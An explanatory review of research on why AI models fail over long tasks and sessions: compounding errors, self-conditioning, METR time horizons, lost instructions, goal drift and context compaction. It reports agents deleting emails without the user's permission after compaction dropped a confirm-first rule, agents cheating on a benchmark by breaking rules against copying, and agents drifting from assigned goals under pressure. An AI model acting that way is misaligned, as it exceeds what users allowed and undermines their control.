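A model can fail at a long task because it lacks knowledge, makes a bad plan or carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the last, so they gave the model both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan is the one or more words the model receives at every turn. The model looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the result. In one example, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) bring the total to 57, and then "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) bring it to −39.

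Seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights received one word per turn, with thinking mode off. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not reach that failure rate until turn 69. A model with constant accuracy would reach it by turn 15 only if it got no more than about 95.5% of its turns right, and these models started out better than that.

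Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy turn by turn, counting a new total as correct if it followed from the previous one, even when the previous one was wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on. Around a tenth of samples had answers in the wrong format, which explained some of the mistakes, but most of the mistakes were real.

The task seems to be hard because the models must keep track of a changing total while doing something else. They stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. They slowly got worse when they were given the numbers directly and had to add each to a running total, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up.

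Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though most of the smaller ones already had perfect accuracy on the first turn. The benefit of size did not appear to shrink as models grew, but the experiment tested at most four sizes in each family, too few to establish how far this trend continues.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

A model's prompt is much longer at turn 100 than at turn 1, and the experiments with padded prompts showed that extra length alone can hurt accuracy. The longer prompt also contains the model's earlier answers, some of them wrong. A model tends to make more errors when the history already contains its own errors, which is called self-conditioning. In an ordinary run, length and past errors increase together.

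To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these were wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, with the number of turns unchanged, the errors are responsible for the additional loss.

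Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Length had little effect on very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained mistakes, and this self-conditioning was, if anything, stronger in larger models.

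Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is unwanted in-context learning. A model that continues text in the most likely way treats a record full of wrong sums much as it treats a set of demonstrations. The flipped-label experiments fit this explanation, since there too the large models followed the wrong examples.

Thinking mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that training with rewards for correct answers makes a model less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees. Two features of the setup may also have helped: the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Writing out steps may not be enough by itself, because Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step continued to self-condition, although in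 that test the researchers had to generate the earlier reasoning artificially.

The researchers tried two other remedies. Showing the model only the most recent turns clearly helped, because in this task the latest total contains everything that matters from the past. That is rarely true of a customer's case. Having the model recheck its previous total before each update helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks then filled up their context windows and made them fail sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

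There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). But they looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it still doesn't know how to do the task, so only the tests with altered histories can distinguish the two explanations.

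### Long sums in a single answer

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in one answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. The results for models in thinking mode are from 2025. The last column shows the error rate each result would imply if the formula p^t held.

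| Model | Steps in one answer | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These numbers aren't comparable with the 15 turns of Qwen3-32B, which had to answer without reasoning and couldn't see the whole list in advance. A list of numbers can also be added in any order, so in principle a model doesn't need a long chain of steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is much harder to split up. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped a great deal.

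OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the top two models, but the 2025 gap between those models is still instructive because both would have looked perfect on a sum of 20 numbers.

### A ledger of 400 records

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored three parts of a task separately, since a single score for the whole answer can't show what went wrong. The model, Qwen3-8B, received 400 records one at a time, each with a short code, two numbers and a random token. It had to reply with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate. The model's answers stayed in its history, right or wrong.

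In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never lost count. Its error rate on codes and sums increased slightly at most. But the risk of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, and a repeat on another machine gave almost the same result.

Some of these late mistakes were duplicates that the model missed. After step 200, it missed 20 of 80 duplicates from 150 records back and 8 of 80 from 300 back, but it got no worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 records earlier. The rest were false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a duplicate. These rose from one in the first half of the runs to 39 in the second.

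Distance can't be the only cause of the misses, because the model did better at 300 records than at 150. Codes repeated after 300 records must have first appeared among the first 100, so an advantage for text near the start of the prompt could explain the better result. The false alarms look more like confusion among a growing number of similar codes, but Serval's design can't separate such confusion from the effects of time and length.

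Self-conditioning probably isn't the whole explanation either. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the risk of a mistake about duplicates still rose after step 200, but that comparison is based on only five late errors on each machine.

#### What inserted text did to the count

Serval then placed extra text before each new record. The table shows the results from the second machine.

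| Text before each record | Runs | Runs with a wrong count | Risk of a first duplicate mistake per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0.39% |
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 20 | 20 | 0.48% |
| List of codes already seen | 20 | 20 | 0.19% |
| The rules of the task | 8 | 6 | 14% |

Irrelevant text made the model lose count in every run, as it did on the first machine. The model rarely recovered, so 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had the wrong count. The added length probably doesn't explain this, since the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer than without the insertion. The insertion affected the sums much less, if at all.

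The list of codes helped with duplicates, as intended, but it also made the count fail. Repeating the rules was worse, as the model made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in every run. A shop that plans to repeat its gift-card rule next to every message might have the same problem, although this result comes from only eight runs of a small model. In a follow-up, Serval replaced the real codes in the list with invented ones in the same layout. The count failed in 19 of 20 runs with each list, so there is no sign that relevant insertions are safer, but the margins of error were too wide to show that the two lists had the same effect.

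#### A planted error and an exact reminder

To find out what the count depended on, Serval changed one of the model's answers around step 100 so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a line with the last correct count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

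In the running sum, past mistakes in the altered histories made new ones more likely. This error spread without any new mistakes, because the model kept correctly adding one to a wrong number. The model would have scored 100% from then on by Sinha and colleagues' turn-by-turn measure.

Serval next combined the reminder with the irrelevant text, in runs of 200 steps. The count failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral filler of the same length didn't help, and 19 runs failed with it. A single reminder right after the first error was unreliable. Of 15 runs that received one, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered for a while and then relapsed, one recovered only briefly and five never recovered. The last run ended too soon to tell.

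The experiment shows that the model will use a correct value from outside rather than the wrong one in its own history, as long as the reminders continue. It doesn't show that the model can keep track by itself, because the reminder leaves it with little to do except add one. In the shop's case, a few lines of ordinary code could calculate the balance and add it to the start of each message.

Nearly all of these results come from one model with 8 billion weights, compressed to about four bits per weight and run with thinking mode off. The task was artificial and in French, and its count only ever went up by one. Without inserted text, the 14-billion version of Qwen3 never lost count, but the 32-billion version lost count in 2 of 20 runs and the 4-billion version in 14. Larger versions were much better at avoiding duplicates. Late in the run, the 32-billion version's risk of producing one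 was about 28 times lower than the 8-billion version's.

A constant error rate also seems to fit the largest model's runs poorly. Five of its 20 runs went wrong within 25 steps, and six had no error in all 400. If the error rate were constant and low enough to leave six runs without an error, we would expect only one or two to fail that early. Serval treats this pattern as tentative, and 20 runs are very few.

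### Tasks measured in human hours

The best-known measure of long tasks uses human working time instead of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has skilled professionals attempt software tasks and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

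The horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the longer record.

The estimates for the newest models are much less certain, because METR has few tasks that are still too hard for them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit, although the model sometimes misread subtle instructions.

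METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remains exponential on tasks that software can check, but models are weaker at work that takes judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful but rated the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year before.

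The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handles human task times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the times were unusually fast or slow.

#### An hour of work is not a fixed number of steps

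GPT-5 has a METR horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. These results don't fit the p^t model with hours in place of steps. That model assumes every hour of human work carries the same risk of a fatal error, so tasks of equal length would have the same chance of success. For most of these tasks, whether GPT-5 could do the task at all mattered more than random slips.

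Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of that time. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

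Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and the people timed on them had no previous experience of the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

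The comparison is less damning than the multiples suggest. The 26.7-hour figure was inferred from other benchmark scores, and METR doesn't trust even its direct measurements in that range. Some of the work inside the companies may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam addresses. But METR's own studies support the same conclusion, since agents did worse on messier tasks and when the grading covered the whole result instead of just automatic tests. For the shop, a record of its own returns would be a better guide than either number.

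### How agents escape p^t

A programming agent may take hundreds of actions on a task that would take a person a day. If any single mistake made the whole task fail, an agent would need to get each action right 99.8% of the time to have an even chance of completing 300 actions. It can succeed with lower accuracy because it can undo most mistakes in a program. The agent runs a test, the error message enters its prompt, and it tries again. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems.

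A small extension of the model shows how much this changes. Suppose that correct work goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that the agent repairs faulty work with probability r. Over a long task, new faults and repairs balance out, so the share of the time in which the work is correct settles at

$$\frac{r}{r + e}$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and a 50% chance of repairing an existing fault, the chance that its work is correct levels off at 98%, however long the task goes on. If it repairs only 5% of faults per step, its work is correct 83% of the time. Without repair, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps with no error is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

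The outcome then depends on how well the agent can detect a fault. Sinha and colleagues' models checked their totals with the same unreliable arithmetic that produced them. A failed test, like Serval's exact reminder, brings in correct information from outside the model. This may be one reason agents have advanced fastest on tasks that software can check. Another is that developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding every answer that passes.

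Work that splits into independent pieces avoids the problem more simply. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could each do one. If the shop handles 1,000 unrelated one-step requests with 99% accuracy, each in a fresh prompt, it should expect about ten wrong decisions, none of which affect the other customers.

Within a single return, the shop has to watch for actions it can't undo. An agent can simply rerun a failed program, but it may not be able to recover money sent to the wrong card. A check that compares the refund with the payment record has to run before the transfer, because an agent that found the error one step later could correct only its notes.

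## Why do instructions and decisions get lost in long sessions?

A model can make every calculation correctly and still lose track of a long session. Suppose a customer spends an afternoon sorting out a large order with a shop's model. The customer begins by asking to approve each refund before the model issues it, but two hours later the model ignores this rule and issues one without asking. The customer changes the delivery address twice, and the model sends a replacement to the first, outdated address. The model assumes from the opening message that a lamp arrived broken, and sticks to this even after the customer explains that it was just the wrong colour. After a string of complaints, the model's goal shifts from applying the policy to granting whatever will please the customer.

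These failures need different remedies. A wrong assumption can cause problems within two messages, while outdated values become a problem when there are many of them. Recent models rarely abandon a goal under pressure alone, but they may copy another model that has abandoned it. Rules are most likely to be lost when software shortens the conversation history.

### A question that arrives in pieces

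In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours.

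A small model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces, so a model often had several attempts. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list. These are GPT-4.1's scores:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
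|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of many documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% from their original level when the pieces of an instruction were spread over a conversation. They fell by only 5% when the pieces were in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Two models that reason before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the rest. In a smaller test with two OpenAI models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

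Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each form and used the spread of the scores S to separate two kinds of loss:

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S) \qquad\qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score (P₉₀), which represents its good runs. Unreliability is the gap between P₉₀ and the 10th-percentile score (P₁₀), which represents its bad runs. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

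The paper concludes that models mostly become less reliable rather than less able, but its measures of aptitude and unreliability don't cleanly separate the two. In four of the six tasks, answers are scored only as right or wrong. On these tasks, a model that solves a problem in eight runs out of ten scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. So does a model that solves it in only three, although it is clearly worse at the problem.

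In these conversations, models tend to propose a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on that answer even when later messages contradict it. One remedy Laban and colleagues tried was to have the user restate every piece in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with all the pieces in one message, 59.1% with one piece per message, and 76.6% when the user also restated them at the end. That final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the conversation before it. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model list their requirements, then take the list to a new conversation.

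GPT-4o was still unreliable in conversations when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was set to zero. Its unreliability was about 30 points, compared with 2.8 for single messages. Translation was an exception to the general loss, as GPT-4o and its smaller version translated documents about equally well whether they received the sentences all at once or two at a time. This is presumably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one.

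A mistaken assumption can last much longer when no user corrects it. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) describes how Google's researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon. In the 1996 game, the player has to bring a thirsty guard lemonade, while in the 2004 remake the guard wants tea. The model wrongly treated the tea as necessary and spent many hours looking for it. Early decisions can be just as persistent in programming. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements change, and the code tends to become more repetitive and tangled.

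Laban and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and they gave out facts on a schedule, which real users don't do. Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem can be fixed. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models get lost because they misunderstand what users mean, not because they lack ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide good evidence for that view in *Found in Conversation*. They trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights to behave in a conversation as they do when they get the full instruction at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, without any help from a stronger model. But Chen and colleagues also report that, in May 2026, even leading models still performed worse in conversation than when given the full instruction at once.

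### Old values that compete with the new one

When a customer changes their address, the prompt contains both the old and new addresses, but only the new one is correct. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, studied this problem with a psychology test of proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts memory for later information about the same thing. For example, a patient's blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on discharge, and the model has to give the latest reading. In the main experiment, the prompt listed values for 46 variables in random order, with 3 to 400 values for each, and asked for the last value of every variable.

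Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of values per variable doubled. Larger models declined more slowly. With 400 values per variable, the largest models were still fairly accurate, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to about zero. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same variable.

The right values weren't hard to find. With 400 values for each variable, the list has 18,400 entries, but a variable's last value is on average only about 45 entries from the end. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the prompt length constant, so length can't be the main cause. Telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier values barely helped.

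*Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that attention has no way to switch off an outdated entry. The causal mask probably makes this worse. A model computes the vectors for an old reading before it reaches the new one, so those vectors can't show that the old reading is out of date. The current reading can get more attention than an old one only by scoring higher. If two outdated readings each have a score of 0, the current one needs a score of about 2.9 to receive 90% of the attention. Against 399 outdated readings, it needs about 8.2. As with other distractors, the required score grows with the logarithm of the number of outdated readings, which at least fits the shape of the decline.

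In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), old values disrupted recall of new ones more than new values disrupted recall of old ones in all 39 models tested. Studies of people who memorise pairs of words typically find the opposite. Users would have trouble noticing the errors, since more than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

### Agents that move away from their goal

A goal can shift gradually, which makes the change harder to spot than a single wrong detail, such as an address. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt might tell the agent to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. News articles and emails then push it towards profit, without ordering it to change its goal. The main drift score is the share of the budget that the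 agent puts into suitable stocks without this pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. If pressure reduces the share from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Drift was much lower when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the alternative.

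A firmly worded goal was less effective in another version of the experiment, where the agent pursued profit for a set period as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions and then had to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell some it already held. Agents were generally worse at selling unsuitable stocks than at avoiding new ones.

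Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the original instruction alone explained the agents' drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies and actions with random strings. Drift grew with the number of these random replies in the history, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as models in the running-sum experiment copied their own mistakes. The paper calls this evidence only suggestive. The score also counts it as drift when an agent starts producing random strings, though that agent has stopped doing the task rather than adopted a new goal.

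*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed practically no drift over 30 steps of the same kind of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking mode off, continued in the wrong direction. Thinking models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

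Models can also keep pursuing a goal that no longer applies. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to follow the new one. In thinking mode, Claude usually followed it.

The takeover results come from a single GPT-4o mini history, and unclear instructions caused part of the drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated explicitly that stocks it already held counted as part of the budget. Still, the shop should be careful if it lets a cheap model open each conversation and passes difficult cases to a better one. If the cheap model has already promised several exceptions to the policy, the better one may keep granting them.

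### What a summary leaves out

Compaction can remove the original instruction from the prompt altogether, whereas in the experiments so far it was still there. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenCode, an open-source harness for programming agents. After each of the model's turns, the harness compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold, which most harnesses set at 90% to 95% of the context window. At the threshold, the harness prompts the model to summarize what it has done, what it should do next, which files it is changing and which of the user's constraints should persist. It then replaces the history with a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The next summary covers a history that begins with the previous summary.

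A rule in the system prompt therefore remains after every compaction, but a rule from a user's message is lost unless each new summary repeats it. The shop's refund policy would normally be kept, while the customer's request to approve each refund could be lost.

#### Thirty emptied inboxes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens, and the user then sent a message such as "continue".

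The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary kept the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so the missing rule was very likely the main cause. But when the user restated the rule straight after compaction, 13 sessions still ended in deletions. In the paper's printed example, the summary also described the task as carrying out deletions rather than suggesting them, and repeating one sentence may not be enough to correct that.

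#### Three rules and thirty summaries

Salle and colleagues measured the same kind of loss with stronger models and longer tasks. On ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The user's first message forbids copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything but original work. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness had explicitly asked for constraints. The models differed enormously:

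| Model | Rules kept per summary, out of three | Summaries that kept all three | Summaries that kept none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.49 | 57% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 10% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.27 | 1% | 80% |

About a third of the rules were left after ten compactions. If every summary had been as likely to drop a rule as the first, which kept 69% of them, only 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%, would have been left, so the risk isn't constant. A rule that makes it into the first summary is much more likely to stay, and some models copy rules more carefully than others.

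In these benchmark runs, the agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain why they cheated. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead explain why the rules were missing, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

They also looked at 44 real programming sessions and found 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, but summaries dropped only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what to change. An agent that forgets what it was building can look at its files, but an instruction like "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation. Summaries focus on what the agent needs to continue working, and it can do that without knowing what it mustn't do.

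#### Why the estimates differ so much

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. When they inserted a rule into long histories, summaries kept it only 17% of the time on average. Most of their tests used open models, and their histories were partly artificial. They reached 100,000 tokens by joining an average of 128 separate chats, so a rule from the first chat could easily look irrelevant to a model summarising the last. Retention was lowest on these histories. But they also tested 126 rules that occurred naturally in programming tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

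Rules are more likely to get lost when the history is long. On one set of agent sessions, the better methods kept about 90% of the rules when the history had 10,000 tokens, and far fewer at 100,000. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens makes poor use of the full history and produces short, inconsistent summaries. Compacting earlier would keep each history shorter but require more compactions, each of which can lose a rule.

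Users can make rules a little more likely to survive a summary. Rules near the end of the history, closer to the summary request, were usually retained more often. Calling a rule important also helped. With the best open setup, doing so raised retention on the agent sessions from 24.4% to 38.3%, but most rules were still lost.

### Why the work itself often survives

Compaction harmed task performance much less. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 or more and 0.38 with the lowest threshold, where it also compacted far more often, about 28 times per run.

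Which model writes the summary can matter more than when it is written. Using the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to write it lowered GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, but made no clear difference to Opus 4.6's score. These figures are rough because they come from only three papers, with two runs per paper in each setting.

Removing old material may even help, because old lookup results can contain distractors and outdated values. Salle and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that clearing these results improved performance on one of its internal search tests by 29%. In Salle and colleagues' own tests on PaperBench, though, clearing old results in addition to summarising made little difference.

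Salle and colleagues argue that benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is, because the goal never changes and the agent's files record its progress. In a conversation about a return, by contrast, the shop's database records the orders and refunds, but the customer's request to approve each refund appears only in their message.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried storing such rules separately from the summary. A small model with 9 billion weights reads only the user's messages and copies any rule it finds into a list, which the harness attaches to each new summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the inserted rules. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that obeyed the rule rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

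The method adds rules to the list but never removes them. If the customer later tells the model to stop asking and just issue the refunds, the list will contain both instructions, and the model will again have to work out which is current.

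## Would notes, retrieval or retraining hold the knowledge better?

A list of rules that software attaches to every summary is a simple kind of note, and someone has to keep it correct. The shop could also let the model write notes from its own past attempts, search the rulebook for each question, or train the rules into the model. For a rulebook that fits easily in the prompt, these alternatives mostly save money or memory, and they often reduce accuracy somewhat. They are more useful for material that doesn't fit and for lessons that nobody has written down.

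### Prompts written from past mistakes

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn failed attempts into better instructions. GEPA starts with a short prompt and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as an error message, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger validation set. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

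GEPA doesn't always rewrite the best prompt so far. Suppose the shop has three versions of its prompt and four test cases, and 1 marks a right decision:

| Prompt | Gift card | Damage | Exchange | Late return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every case and better on one. It keeps B, the only prompt that handles late returns. A has the top score, alone or tied, on three cases and B on two, so GEPA has a 60% chance of picking A for the next rewrite and a 40% chance of picking B. In tests with Qwen3 8B on four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points on average, and always rewriting the best prompt gained 6.1.

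The resulting prompts can be detailed. One grew from a single line asking for a search query to a full page that included advice for particular situations. For example, if the question is about a whole region but the first search found the population of a small parish, the model should search for the region.

GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score over six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9, using between about 1,800 and 7,100 attempts per task. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to earn higher scores, reached 48.9 after 24,000 attempts per task, though it did better than GEPA on competition mathematics. Prompts developed with Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, so a team that changes models may be able to keep its learned instructions.

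Rewriting a whole text can make it worse, a risk that GEPA limits by testing each new version. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case without such a test. An agent using an earlier method had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and scored 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and the score dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

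"Agentic Context Engineering" introduces ACE, a method that keeps notes as a list of separate items, each with counts of how often it helped or misled. After each attempt, one call to the model draws lessons and another turns them into new items. Ordinary code merges these into the list, and a similarity check removes duplicates. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average from 42.4% to 59.4%. It reached 57.2% without seeing the right answers, because the agent could tell whether its code had run.

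Without such feedback, notes can lower accuracy. When ACE updated its notes during a test on labelling financial documents, with no correct answers to learn from, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Notes are easy to correct, though, because a manager can read them and delete a bad item.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets a model revise the procedure for writing notes. It reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with about a fifth as many attempts, but those gains may not carry over to new tasks.

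### Five wins in fifteen

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, from November 2026, tested how well GEPA, ACE and TF-GRPO carry over, using five tasks and three models with about 8 billion weights. TF-GRPO draws lessons by comparing several attempts at the same task. The baselines were an instruction to work step by step and a prompt with three worked examples. The best of the three methods significantly beat the better baseline in only five of the 15 combinations of model and task.

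Some of those wins had little to do with learning. On a test of following instructions, GEPA's final prompt for Gemma 4 beat step-by-step prompting by 6.9 points, but GEPA's starting prompt had scored 1.2 points higher than its final one. Other gains came from formatting. Ministral 3 started giving short answers that the automatic grader could match, and Gemma 4 more often put its final answer in the required box. When a model extracted the answers, the gains shrank substantially.

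Agrawal and colleagues had reported that GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score on HotpotQA by 20 points, but here it lowered the score by 1.5 points. Their system had separate prompts for steps such as writing search queries, so GEPA may have had more to improve.

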